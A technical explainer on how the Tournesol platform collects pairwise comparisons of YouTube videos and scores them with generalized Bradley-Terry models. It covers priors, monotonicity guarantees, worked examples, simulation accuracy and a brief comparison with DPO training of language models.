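# How Tournesol compares YouTube videos in pairs and turns the comparisons into scores

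## How do contributors compare two videos, and why compare instead of rate?

Tournesol (French for "sunflower") is an open-source website on which volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wider audience. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a scientist at the Swiss university EPFL who also makes science videos on YouTube, spent a year building it with a few friends in their spare time. In April 2021 they created a non-profit, the Tournesol Association, to support it, as Hoang recounted in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. Recommendation algorithms learn from what people post and click. In *Tournesol* (2021), the paper that introduced the platform, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that a malicious group can poison. They therefore want a large, secure collection of human judgments about what algorithms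 ought to recommend. Tournesol turns these judgments into a score for each video, and the founders hope that large platforms will one day use the scores.

Visitors can search the recommended videos on the website. A browser extension adds Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube home page, even for people without a Tournesol account. It also puts buttons under each video that let a contributor save the video for later or compare it immediately. Contributors can import their YouTube history to find videos they have already seen. Tournesol's page in the Firefox add-on store listed 1,707 users in May 2026.

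### One comparison, step by step

A contributor starts by choosing any two videos they have watched. Tournesol hides how other people voted on them, according to VentureBeat. This is sensible because, in Reddit research described in the same article, a single extra upvote on a comment could lead to a series of others.

The contributor then answers the one question that everybody gets by default, the main criterion: which of these two videos should be recommended more widely? The answer is the position of a slider between them. In 2021 the slider ran from 0 (the left video is far better) to 100 (the right video is far better). Rescaled so that positive numbers favour the left video, a slider position s becomes a comparison

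r = (50 − s) / 50,

which lies between −1 and 1. A contributor who moderately prefers the left video might stop at 20, which gives r = 0.6. A slider left in the middle gives r = 0, and that is a real answer: the contributor thinks the two videos deserve similar scores. Skipping the question leaves a blank.

The 2021 interface also let contributors state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 3, where 0 had the same effect as skipping. The scoring algorithm used this confidence to compute both the contributor's own scores and their influence on everyone's. The format had changed by September 2024. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), which describes the software that now computes Tournesol's scores, gives a scale of 21 positions from −10 to 10, where −10 is the strongest vote for the first video. A position x therefore becomes r = −x/10. Each record in the paper's description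 holds two videos and one judgment, without a confidence level. The old slider was in effect continuous, while the new scale moves r in steps of 0.1. This change probably loses little useful detail, because few people could justify choosing 63 rather than 64 on the old slider.

After answering the main question, the contributor can also compare the same two videos on any number of optional criteria, such as reliability.

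Contributors also choose whether their comparisons are public. They set this for each video, and a comparison enters the public, downloadable dataset only if both videos are public for that contributor. Otherwise, it stays on Tournesol's server. As a reason for privacy, Hoang and colleagues give the example of someone who upvotes a video that criticises their government or employer and might face retaliation. But outsiders cannot audit private judgments, and an attacker could hide behind them. Private comparisons still count towards the scores, though with less weight.

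Tournesol's 2021 software also recorded how long contributors took to answer and how they moved the slider. The designers hoped to use this to learn which judgments came from careful thought.

### The ten criteria

In 2021 the platform offered ten criteria. Hoang and colleagues showed only the main one by default, partly because it is what ultimately matters for any recommendation algorithm and partly because they feared that ten questions would overwhelm newcomers.

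| Criterion | A video does well on it if ... |
|---|---|
| Should be largely recommended (main criterion) | algorithms ought to show it to many people |
| Reliable and not misleading | nearly all viewers come away with a more accurate picture of the world, whatever their biases |
| Important and actionable | it presents facts and arguments of great consequence, and things to do about them |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | it catches a large audience's attention and makes people curious or ready to question their beliefs |
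| Encourages better habits | it motivates viewers to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | viewers can follow every element that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | a very large audience can understand it |
| Diversity and inclusion | it celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | it is safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
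| Entertaining and relaxing | viewers have a good time and unwind |

The platform's wiki explained each criterion at length, but the designers warned researchers not to assume that contributors read the explanations. They expected most people to go by the name. This hardly matters for "layman-friendly", but two contributors comparing videos on "resilience to backfiring risks" may well interpret the criterion differently.

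In 2021, Hoang and colleagues found that most pairs of the ten criteria correlated only weakly, which suggests that contributors treated them as separate questions. But "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" overlapped enough that the researchers called them somewhat redundant, and "important and actionable" correlated closely with "encourages better habits".

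The correlations shrank when only the top 10% of videos were kept. The authors expected this from Berkson's paradox, a statistical side effect of selection. If a video needs a high total over two qualities to reach the top group, any video in the group that is weak on one must be strong on the other. This weakens the correlation between the two qualities within the group, even if they rise together across the whole collection. The result helps users somewhat, because they mostly see top videos, and among those the optional criteria provide more separate information. Selection alone can produce this effect, so it isn't evidence that contributors judge the best videos more finely.

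The optional criteria help users sort recommendations. Tournesol scores each criterion separately, and users set the weight of each one with sliders. The site then ranks videos by the weighted sum of their scores. For example, if video A scores 80 for reliability and 20 for entertainment, and video B scores 50 and 60, then B wins 110 to 100 with equal weights. If a user doubles the weight of reliability, A wins 180 to 160. Such reversals must have been common in the 2021 data, in which more than 50 videos were "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other video beat them on every criterion.

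The designers acknowledged that a weighted sum is a crude way to combine the criteria. They noted that a reasonably reliable video seems vastly better than a misleading one, while an extremely reliable video does not seem vastly better than a reasonably reliable one. A sum with fixed weights gives both improvements the same weight. They left finding a better method as an open problem.

### The case against stars

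Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons after considering a simpler option, which was to have people rate each video with one to five stars or on a Likert scale (the row of graded answers used in questionnaires). They were concerned that contributors would overuse the ends of the scale and that the same number would mean different things to different people. In their example, a mathematics video reviewed only by very rigorous people might get a worse reliability score than a sloppier video on another topic, because the sloppier video's reviewers were less demanding.

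Comparisons avoid much of the problem that some contributors rate more strictly than others, because a strict contributor is strict with both videos. One contributor might give two videos three stars and two stars, while a more generous one might give them five and four. If asked to compare the videos, both would prefer the same one.

If someone gives five stars to every video they like, their ratings don't show which of those videos is best, and that is the information a recommendation system needs most. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by members of the Tournesol Association, illustrates this with climate videos. Anyone can quickly rate a denialist video as harmful and an expert's talk as reliable. Deciding which of two good explainers should be recommended more is harder, but the answer is more informative.

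Comparisons only partly avoid the problem of personal scales, however, because Tournesol asks by how much one video is better, and people use the slider in their own ways too. The 2021 paper shows two contributors who had judged similar videos, one keeping close to the middle and the other favouring the extremes. It attributes the resulting gaps between their scores to style rather than real disagreement. A simple choice between left and right would remove that problem, but it wouldn't record the strength of the preference. Comparisons also don't show how good either video is in absolute terms, since two dreadful videos can produce the same r as two excellent ones.

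Comparing requires a contributor to keep two videos in mind at once. Hoang and colleagues concede in *Solidago* that this seems more demanding than rating one video, and that fewer users may stay as a result. They also suggest that the extra effort may lead to more thoughtful judgments, and they cite research in which more thoughtful judgments were less biased against outsiders.

Fageot and colleagues report that most published work favours comparisons over ratings. They cite three empirical papers that do, and know of only one that argues the opposite, by Wang and Shah in 2019. That paper deserves attention because it studies ratings from people who use the numbers in arbitrarily different ways, the same problem that worried Tournesol's designers.

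*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which is unrelated to Tournesol, tested language models that judged academic papers either one at a time or against each other. Methods that rated papers one at a time gave scores that were 1.98 to 2.78 points too high, compared with 0.04 to 0.67 points for comparative methods. The inflated scores led to poor decisions about which papers to accept. On a sample of 232 papers, direct rating was right 42.2% of the time, while rejecting every paper would have been right 60.3% of the time. Elo, the method that turns chess players' wins and losses into ratings, was right 64.2% of the time.

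Yet direct ratings separated good papers from bad ones about as well as Elo did. The chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scored above a randomly chosen rejected one was 0.682 with direct ratings and 0.672 with Elo. So the ratings were inflated, but their order was roughly right. For a site that only ranks videos, inflation would be harmless if all contributors inflated equally. It becomes a problem when some contributors are more generous than others and they rate different videos. The study therefore supports the designers' complaint about inflated scores, but gives little reason to think that one judge's ratings would order videos worse than the same judge's comparisons. Its judges were also machines, so it does not address the mental effort required of human volunteers.

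Fageot and colleagues suggest collecting both ratings and comparisons. In their simulations with 100 items, comparisons did slightly better than ratings when each answer took the same effort. They also tested cases where a comparison took three or eight times as much effort as a rating and errors about the best items counted most. The simulated user rated items first and then mostly compared those that had scored well. Under these conditions, a mixture beat either kind alone. In the most striking case, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9, and it stayed near 0.9 as long as each kind of question received at least a tenth of the total effort. The mixture works because ratings quickly rule out the bad items, so the user can spend the more demanding comparisons on separating the good ones.

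The gain can't be assumed to be as large on Tournesol. The budget in the striking case was 100,000 units for 100 items, enough to rate every item a thousand times, and Fageot and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect several independent ratings of one item from one person. The simulated ratings also all shared a single neutral point, so they didn't test the problem of strict and generous raters. Tournesol's developers still seem to find the basic idea sound, since they listed direct assessments among possible additions to the software in 2024. Fageot and colleagues also remark that most of the effort with long videos goes into watching them, so comparing two videos may add little effort once a person has watched both.

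### What people have compared so far

Hoang and colleagues reported that by September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons among more than 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user and, since each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video. The typical user and the typical video had fewer. In 2021, a few contributors had supplied most of the data and the majority very little. Hoang told VentureBeat that the lack of data was "by far" the project's main limitation.

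Among 35,000 videos there are about 612 million pairs, too many for volunteers to compare, and contributors had compared at most one in about 3,200. If people have compared A with B and B with C, there is some basis for placing A relative to C, so contributors do not need to compare every pair. But this works only when a chain of comparisons connects the two videos. When Hoang and colleagues drew the network of compared videos in 2021, it had a dense centre and many videos with few links to the rest. Where links are few, it is hard to be sure that two videos' scores are on the same scale.

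This pattern follows from letting contributors choose the pairs. A system that chose them could select neglected videos or link distant parts of the network. The 2021 paper discusses this option but notes that the most informative pair is often one the contributor has not watched, while the easiest pair to judge is two videos fresh in their memory. The extension's buttons favour pairs that are easy to judge.

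Because contributors choose which videos to compare, the collection also leans towards good videos. People mostly enter videos they think are worth recommending, and few will sit through a bad one to mark it down. A video with an average score on Tournesol is therefore probably much better than the average YouTube video, and the software has to correct for this before it can score a video that nobody has compared. The designers also expected young, technically minded men to be overrepresented among contributors, which would affect both which videos are compared and which ones win.

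## How does the generalized Bradley-Terry model turn one person's comparisons into scores?

A Tournesol contributor makes a series of judgments such as "A over B by 0.6" and "B over C by 0.2", some of which may contradict each other. The software has to find the scores, one per video, that best fit these judgments. Its method extends a model that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised in the late 1920s to rank chess players, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses, from wine tasting and journal citations to the development of large language models.

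### The classical model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If A has strength 6, B has 3 and C has 1, then A beats B with probability 6/9, or 67%, B beats C with probability 75%, and A beats C with probability 6/7, or 86%. As odds, these are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. Multiplying the first two odds gives the third, so the odds of A beating C follow from the other two pairs.

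It is easier to work with the logarithms of the strengths, which are the scores. In the example they are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Where odds multiply, differences between scores add up. If t is A's score minus B's, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give even chances, and a lead of one point gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

In practice the scores are unknown, and the model has to run backwards from the results. It looks for the scores that would have made the observed results most probable. If someone prefers A to B three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or 1.10. The usual way to do this is to minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. For one comparison r, equal to 1 if A wins and −1 if B wins, the loss is

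ln(1 + exp(−r t)).

A well-known weakness of this method is that an item that wins all its comparisons has an infinite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. This is rare in a sports league with many matches, but it would be common on Tournesol, because a person with consistent tastes never votes against their favourite video. The standard remedy is to add a prior or some other penalty on large scores.

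### What went wrong with graded answers

In 2021 Tournesol used this same loss but applied it to slider positions, so r could take any value from −1 to 1. If r = 0, then exp(−r t) = 1 and the loss is ln 2, whatever the scores are. Suppose a contributor's other comparisons have put A six points above B. If the contributor then compares the two directly and leaves the slider in the middle, they mean that A and B deserve similar scores, but the gap stays at six. Hoang and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper that an answer of 0 was equivalent to not contributing at all, and called for a better model.

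Weak preferences caused a related problem. With r = 0.1, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.1 t)), which keeps falling as t grows. A judgement that A was very slightly better therefore kept pushing the two scores apart, although gently. They stopped only because another part of the 2021 formula pulled each contributor's scores towards the global ones. Contributors used the slider to say how far apart the videos should be, but the software used it to set how hard to push them apart.

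### From a root law to a family of models

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, start from a different question: what comparisons would one expect between two equally good videos? The answer is a probability distribution f, which they call the root law. It should be symmetric, since neither of two equal videos has an advantage. Once f is fixed, the probability of a comparison r between videos whose scores differ by t is

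p(r) ∝ f(r) exp(r t),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each choice of f gives one member of the generalized Bradley-Terry (GBT) family.

Suppose a slider has only three positions, −1, 0 and 1, and the root law gives each a probability of one third. If A scores one point higher than B, then t = 1, and the factor exp(r t) is 0.37 for r = −1, 1 for r = 0 and 2.72 for r = 1. Dividing each factor by their sum, 4.09, gives probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. A's lead shifts probability towards the answer that favours A, and a larger lead would shift more.

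The dividing step is where the most useful function in the theory comes from. Take the average of exp(r t) over the root law, and then its logarithm:

Φ(t) = ln(average of exp(r t), with r drawn from f).

Φ is the cumulant-generating function of f. In the three-position example, the average is 4.09/3 = 1.36, so Φ(1) = 0.31. The exact probability of a comparison is f(r) exp(r t − Φ(t)).

The slope of Φ at t is the expected comparison when the scores differ by t. This is because differentiating the logarithm gives the average of r weighted by f(r) exp(r t), and these weights are proportional to the probabilities of the different answers. In the example, the slope is 0.67 − 0.09, or about 0.58. The second derivative is the variance of the comparison, which is always positive, so the expected comparison rises with the score difference. If comparisons run from −1 to 1, the expected comparison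 approaches those limits without reaching them, and every value strictly between them matches exactly one value of t.

### The loss and its single minimum

The negative logarithm of f(r) exp(r t − Φ(t)) is Φ(t) − r t − ln f(r). The last term does not depend on the scores and can be dropped, which leaves

Φ(t) − r t

as the loss for one comparison. It is smallest where the slope of Φ equals r, that is, where the expected comparison equals the one the contributor gave. For r = 0 this happens at t = 0. An answer in the middle of the slider now pulls the two scores together, and a slight preference asks for a small gap.

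The prior supplies the rest. Before seeing any data, the model assumes that each score comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ². Its negative logarithm is the squared score divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The full loss for one contributor is therefore

(1 / 2σ²) × (sum of the squared scores) + (sum over all comparisons of Φ(t) − r t).

The scores that minimise it are the most probable ones given both the prior and the comparisons. They are the contributor's raw scores.

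There is exactly one such set of scores. Each comparison's term curves upwards as t changes, because the second derivative of Φ is a variance and subtracting the straight line r t does not alter the curvature. A sum of such terms can't have two separate minima, because it would have to curve downwards somewhere between them. It can be flat in some directions, though. Adding 10 to every score, for example, changes no difference between scores, so the comparison terms stay the same. The prior's squared terms curve upwards in every direction, so adding them leaves a single lowest point.

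This matters because the software finds the minimum by successive adjustments. It can start from the contributor's previous scores to save time, and Tournesol's documentation page *Preference learning* says that the starting point is not supposed to affect the result.

At the minimum, the pulls on each video balance, which gives a compact description of a raw score:

score = σ² × (sum over the video's comparisons of r minus the expected r).

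Here r is positive when the comparison favours the video being scored. A video has a positive score if, on balance, it did better in its comparisons than the final scores predict. The two videos' differences from the prediction cancel out in each comparison, so a contributor's scores always add up to zero.

The same cancellation applies within any group of videos that no comparison links to the rest. Suppose someone compares two physics lectures with each other and, separately, two prank videos. Each pair's scores will be centred on zero, even if this person thinks far more highly of the lectures. One comparison between a lecture and a prank video would start to separate the two pairs' scores.

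### Choosing a root law

Fageot and colleagues analyze several root laws. The table uses the hyperbolic functions sinh t = (exp(t) − exp(−t))/2, cosh t = (exp(t) + exp(−t))/2, tanh t = sinh t / cosh t and coth t = 1 / tanh t.

| Root law | Possible comparisons | Φ(t) | Expected comparison (slope of Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1 or 1 | ln(cosh t) | tanh t |
| K-level | K evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 | ln[sinh(Kt/(K−1)) / (K sinh(t/(K−1)))] | [K coth(Kt/(K−1)) − coth(t/(K−1))] / (K−1) |
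| Uniform | any value from −1 to 1 | ln(sinh t / t) | coth t − 1/t |
| Gaussian with variance v | any number | v t²/2 | v t |
| Poisson with parameter λ | any whole number | λ(cosh t − 1) | λ sinh t |

The binary law gives the classical model with all scores halved, since its probability of a win is 1 / (1 + exp(−2t)). The paper omits this factor of 2 when it equates the two. The Poisson law suits differences between counts, such as goals in football, and the entry here is for the difference between two independent counts, each with mean λ/2. The paper gives λ cosh t, but Φ must be zero at t = 0; the missing constant doesn't affect the scores. The Gaussian law has the simplest arithmetic, because the expected comparison is proportional to the score difference.

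Tournesol uses the uniform law. Taken literally, it means that a contributor who compares two equally good videos is as likely to push the slider to one end as to leave it in the middle, which is hard to believe of a careful contributor. Fageot and colleagues also describe a law that favours the middle, f(r) = ¾(1 − r²). Without the prior, a comparison of 0.5 implies a gap of 1.80 points under the uniform law and 3.10 under this one. The second gap is larger because equally good videos get answers as strong as 0.5 less often under that law, so such an answer is stronger evidence of a real difference.

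Much of this is a difference in scale, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor wouldn't change the ranking. But changing the root law stretches some scores more than others, so two root laws could rank some videos differently when many comparisons conflict. Fageot and colleagues leave open how scores depend on the root law in general.

### A worked example with two videos

Hoang and colleagues report in *Solidago* that Tournesol's prior gives the squared scores a weight of 0.02. This weight is 1/σ², so the variance is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7.1. The software's documentation lists 7.0 as the default standard deviation.

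Suppose that a contributor has made a single comparison, between A and B. Their scores must add up to zero, so if they differ by t, A has t/2 and B has −t/2. The loss is then 0.005 t² + ln(sinh t / t) − r t, and it is smallest when

coth t − 1/t + 0.01 t = r.

Solving this for a few answers gives the following scores for A. B gets the same number with a minus sign.

| Comparison r | A's score | A's score without the prior |
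|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 3.09 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 | infinite |

The last row is easy to check by hand. For large t, coth t is almost exactly 1, so the equation reduces to 0.01 t = 1/t, which gives t = 10. Without the prior, the expected comparison would have to equal 1, which is impossible for any finite gap.

The prior has little effect on scores from moderate answers, but it limits scores from extreme ones. It is more useful for this than for describing how videos' scores are distributed. If scores had a standard deviation of 7.1, half of all random pairs would differ by more than 6.7 points, and the expected comparison for those pairs would be above 0.85. Contributors would then often place the slider near one of its ends.

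Steps near the ends of the slider also change the score far more than steps in the middle. Moving the answer from 0 to 0.1 raises A's score by 0.15, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 raises it by 1.91. This magnifies differences in how contributors use the slider.

One comparison also leaves a video's score very uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty separately in each direction, the software keeps the other scores fixed and raises or lowers one video's score until the contributor's comparisons become about 2.7 times less probable. After a single answer of 0.5, A has a score of 0.86 and a range from −1.8 to 5.4. The range extends further above the score than below it because an answer of 0.5 is more compatible with A being much better than with A being much worse.

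### Three videos and a contradiction

With a third video, the model combines several comparisons. Suppose the contributor puts A over B by 0.5 and B over C by 0.5. Minimising the loss gives scores of 1.63 for A, 0 for B and −1.63 for C. The contributor has not compared A with C, but the gap of 3.27 between their scores gives an expected comparison of 0.70.

The contributor now compares A with C and again answers 0.5. No set of scores can match all three answers, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The minimum moves to 1.22, 0 and −1.22. These scores imply comparisons of 0.37 between neighbours and 0.60 between A and C, so they miss each of the three answers by roughly 0.1. A's score goes down even though the contributor preferred A in the new comparison, because 0.5 is a weaker preference than the 0.70 that the earlier answers implied.

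If a contributor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same amount, all three videos get a score of 0. Fang and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of Bradley-Terry models, which give each item a single score and so cannot represent circular preferences. A three-way tie is reasonable for a site that has to produce a ranking, but the scores do not show that the contributor had strong opinions about each pair.

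### What a score of zero means

Tournesol runs this calculation separately for each contributor and each criterion, so a contributor's answer on the main criterion doesn't change their scores for reliability.

The model gives a score of zero to any video a contributor has never compared, because only the prior acts on it. A video the contributor has compared many times and placed in the middle can also score zero, so Tournesol keeps raw scores only for videos the contributor has compared. This leaves new videos without a score from that contributor, even if they have consistently favored the channel's other videos. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension that splits a video's score into a part shared by its whole channel and a part of its own, so that a new video's score can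 draw on comparisons of the channel's other videos.

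## Which guarantees hold for these scores, and where do they stop?

If a contributor returns to an old comparison and moves the slider further towards video A, A's raw score should go up. In 2023 Fageot and colleagues proved the monotonicity theorem, which guarantees this for every root law with the bell-curve prior, as long as the other comparisons stay the same. The result isn't obvious from the formula for raw scores, because one changed answer shifts the score of every video linked to A, and those shifts affect A's score in turn.

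### Why a stronger win always helps

The proof starts from the balance of pulls that fixes each raw score. Rearranged, it reads, for every video c,

(score of c) / σ² + (sum over c's comparisons of Φ′(t) − r) = 0,

where Φ′(t), the slope of Φ, is the expected comparison. Now raise r in A's comparison with B by a tiny amount, and write x for the rate at which each video's score changes. Differentiating the condition gives one equation per video:

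x(c) / σ² + (sum over the videos d compared with c of Φ″ × (x(c) − x(d))) = 1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for any other video.

Here Φ″ is the second derivative of Φ at the current gap between c and d, which is always positive.

The coefficients of these equations form a matrix M. Its diagonal entry for c is 1/σ² plus the sum of c's Φ″ values, and its entry for a compared pair is −Φ″. Each diagonal entry therefore exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row by 1/σ², which makes M strictly diagonally dominant. Its inverse N has no negative entries, and the largest entry in each row of N is on the diagonal, so A's rate of change, N(A,A) − N(A,B), is positive.

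In a 2025 paper, Fageot and colleagues explain the last step with a random walk. The walk moves from video to video along the comparisons, and at each step it may end, with a probability that comes from the prior. N(A,B) is proportional to the chance that a walk starting at B ends at A. To end at A, a walk from B must first reach A, and from there it has the same chance of ending at A as a walk that started there. A walk from B is therefore no more likely to end at A than a walk from A.

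Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that when a contributor strengthens a preference for video A, A's lead over every other video grows or stays the same. A therefore can't fall in that contributor's own ranking. A higher score alone would not guarantee this, because other videos could gain even more.

### A mild win can lower the winner

The theorem covers changes to an existing comparison. Adding a new comparison can still lower the winner's score, as it did with the three conflicting answers earlier, and the drop can be large.

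Suppose that A has beaten B at r = 1, which puts A at 5 and B at −5. The contributor then compares A with C, a video they have not compared before, so the calculation places it at 0. For a gap of 5 points the expected comparison is 0.80. With Tournesol's prior and the uniform root law, the possible answers lead to these scores:

| New comparison of A with C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.00 | −5.00 | none |
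| 0 | 2.96 | −5.75 | 2.79 |
| 0.3 | 3.35 | −5.59 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.72 | −5.45 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | −5.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8.16 | −4.08 | −4.08 |

Once A and C have been compared, a stronger answer in favor of A always gives A a higher score, as the theorem requires. But only answers above 0.80 raise A's score relative to making no comparison. At r = 0.3, A wins the comparison but its score falls by 1.65 points, while C loses the comparison and ends up with a score of 2.24.

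A new comparison raises A's score if r is above the expected comparison, lowers it if r is below, and changes nothing if the two are equal. The 2023 paper by Fageot and colleagues states this general rule for the whole list of scores at once, which can't be right as written, because the scores add up to zero and cannot all rise. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot and colleagues restate the rule for the gap between the two videos' scores, where it is also correct.

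The higher a video's score, the more strongly a comparison must favor it to raise that score further. When a video at 1 point is compared with a new video, its score rises only if the answer is above 0.31. This threshold is 0.54 at 2 points and 0.67 at 3 points.

This is statistically reasonable. A's 5 points rested on one extreme answer, and a narrow win over an unknown video suggests that A is less exceptional than it seemed or that C is good, so the model lowers A's score somewhat and raises C's. A contributor who watches the scores may still feel punished for an honest answer. Pushing the slider all the way toward A always raises A's score, because the expected comparison never reaches 1, so anyone who wants to promote A does best to exaggerate or skip the comparison. In their 2025 paper, Fageot and colleagues warn that people who see truthful answers backfire may withdraw their data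 or answer tactically. They were writing about other models, but the concern also applies to mild wins here.

### Scoring videos that nobody has compared

That 2025 paper is mainly about the extension that uses comparisons of a channel's other videos to help score a new one. The general method describes each video by a list of numbers, its features, and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. The model learns the weights from the comparisons and can then score any video whose features are known.

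Monotonicity can fail when videos share weights, so judging a video better than another can lower its score. Fageot and colleagues show this with two features. Video A has features (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). If w is the weight of the first feature, A scores w and B scores 2w. If a contributor says that A is better than B, the only way to put A ahead is to make w negative, which lowers A's score and lowers B's twice as much. C stays at 0. With a prior variance of 50 on the weights and a comparison of r = 1, A ends at −7.1 and B at −14.1, so A has moved ahead of B but dropped below C.

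The preferred video's score can move the wrong way because of the overlap between the two videos' feature lists, which is the sum of the products of matching features. When the videos have different features, the preferred one's score always moves the right way only if this overlap is no larger than either video's overlap with itself. The example fails this condition because A's overlap with B is 2 and its overlap with itself is 1.

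For larger collections, the paper gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for monotone scores. It uses the matrix of all the overlaps, with a positive number λ added to each diagonal entry. If the inverse of this matrix has the same shape as M in the proof above for every positive λ, the paper calls the features a diffusion embedding, and the scores are monotone whatever the comparisons are. Comparisons only add terms −Φ″ off the diagonal and matching positive terms on it, so the total keeps that shape and the random-walk argument still works.

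Grouping videos by channel meets this condition, provided each video belongs to one channel. Suppose the channel's part of a score and the video's own part each have prior variance 50, and video A beats a video from another channel at r = 1. A then scores 7.07, and a video from A's channel that the contributor has never compared scores 3.54. This guarantee also covers repeated comparisons of the same pair and newly added wins with the slider at its end, but adding a milder win can still lower the winner's score.

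Adding a second grouping, for instance by topic, can break the guarantee. The paper's counterexample has five items, with items 1, 2 and 3 together in one grouping and items 3, 4 and 5 together in the other. The guarantee holds with either grouping alone, but with both, strengthening a preference for item 2 over item 3 can lower item 2's score. For any given set of comparisons, a large enough individual part for each item restores the guarantee.

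Features chosen without such care are risky. Fageot and colleagues drew random features for 2 to 15 items, with 1 to 15 features each. The features were usually safe when they outnumbered the items, but much less often when there were more items than features, as on YouTube. Adding an individual part for each item helped considerably.

The paper also tests accuracy on synthetic data. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, averaged over 100 runs, a model with both features and individual parts had lower error than the ordinary GBT model or a model with features alone. In another test, with 20 items in 10 groups and 1,000 runs, the model that included the groups needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given error. Both tests used data generated with the same structure that the better model assumed. How much Tournesol would gain depends on how consistent real channels are, which the tests don't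 measure. The paper names YouTube scoring as an application but reports no deployment.

The model in *The Benefits of Diversity*, published in February 2026, accepts arbitrary features as well as ratings. Fageot and colleagues prove only that strengthening a comparison in this model never narrows the preferred item's lead over the other. This guarantee is much weaker because it allows the outcome in the example with A, B and C, where A pulled ahead of B but fell below C.

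### The same problem in language models

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. A common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses the classical Bradley-Terry loss. Bareilles and colleagues used DPO to train six Llama models from Meta on preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The models came in three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters), each with a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. At each training step, the researchers recorded how the scores of the preferred and rejected answers changed.

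The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. The base models tended to behave better than the instruction-tuned ones, but the researchers call this pattern far from robust.

Their analysis points to the same cause as in the two-feature example. In one small training step, the change in the preferred answer's score is proportional to

(its gradient's overlap with itself) − (its gradient's overlap with the rejected answer's gradient),

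where an answer's gradient lists how strongly each of the model's parameters affects its score. For A and B above, this is 1 − 2 = −1, so A falls. Two answers to the same prompt have much in common, and a large overlap is easy to imagine.

Bareilles and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for DPO and many related methods. If training has reached a well-behaved minimum, adding a preference with a very small weight widens the gap between the two answers' scores, though both scores can fall. They also give a condition under which the preferred answer's own score would rise, but it involves a matrix with a row for every possible answer, and they consider it highly unlikely to hold. The ordinary GBT model avoids the problem because each video has its own parameter.

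### How accurate are the scores in simulations?

Monotone scores can still be wrong, so Fageot and colleagues also tested accuracy in their 2023 paper. They drew true scores for 500 items from a bell curve with variance 1, picked random pairs, generated comparisons from the uniform GBT model and tried to recover the scores. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the squared length of the true ones. The error is 0 if the estimates are exact and 1 if they are all zero.

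Comparing a larger share of the pairs greatly reduced the errors. The researchers fixed this share at 20% for their other two experiments, or about 25,000 comparisons, with each item appearing in about 100. Most Tournesol contributors have made far fewer comparisons, so these two results come from much more favorable conditions than theirs.

When models built for K answer levels scored the data, their error fell as K grew and approached that of the uniform law. The paper describes Tournesol's 21 levels as a compromise between fine distinctions and a manageable choice. It also concludes that a model with discrete levels is preferable when the answers are discrete, but Tournesol uses the uniform law with its 21 positions. The choice of law matters most at the ends of the slider, where a single maximal win gives A 5.00 points under the uniform law and 4.03 under the 21-level law.

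In the last experiment, which varied the strength of the prior, a weak prior gave slightly smaller errors than no prior. Fageot and colleagues conjecture that the best prior variance equals the variance of the true scores, but they do not prove it.

In all three experiments, the simulated contributors behaved exactly as the model assumes. The results show that the method can recover scores under those conditions, but Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is not realistic. For *The Benefits of Diversity*, they generated data for 100 items with the uniform law and scored them with the Gaussian one. The mismatch hardly reduced accuracy, and the correlation with the true scores still approached 1 as the number of answers rose towards 100,000, which is reassuring about the choice of root law. But the simulated answers still depended only on the difference between two fixed scores,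 whereas a real person's standards may drift during an evening of comparing videos.

### How much can one wrong answer change?

Misclicks are very common online, so Fageot and colleagues also wanted a limit on the damage from a single bad comparison. Their theorem on Lipschitz resilience counts how many comparisons someone would have to add, remove or alter to turn one set into another. If that number is n, the distance between the two resulting lists of scores is at most

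4√2 × (largest possible comparison) × σ² × n.

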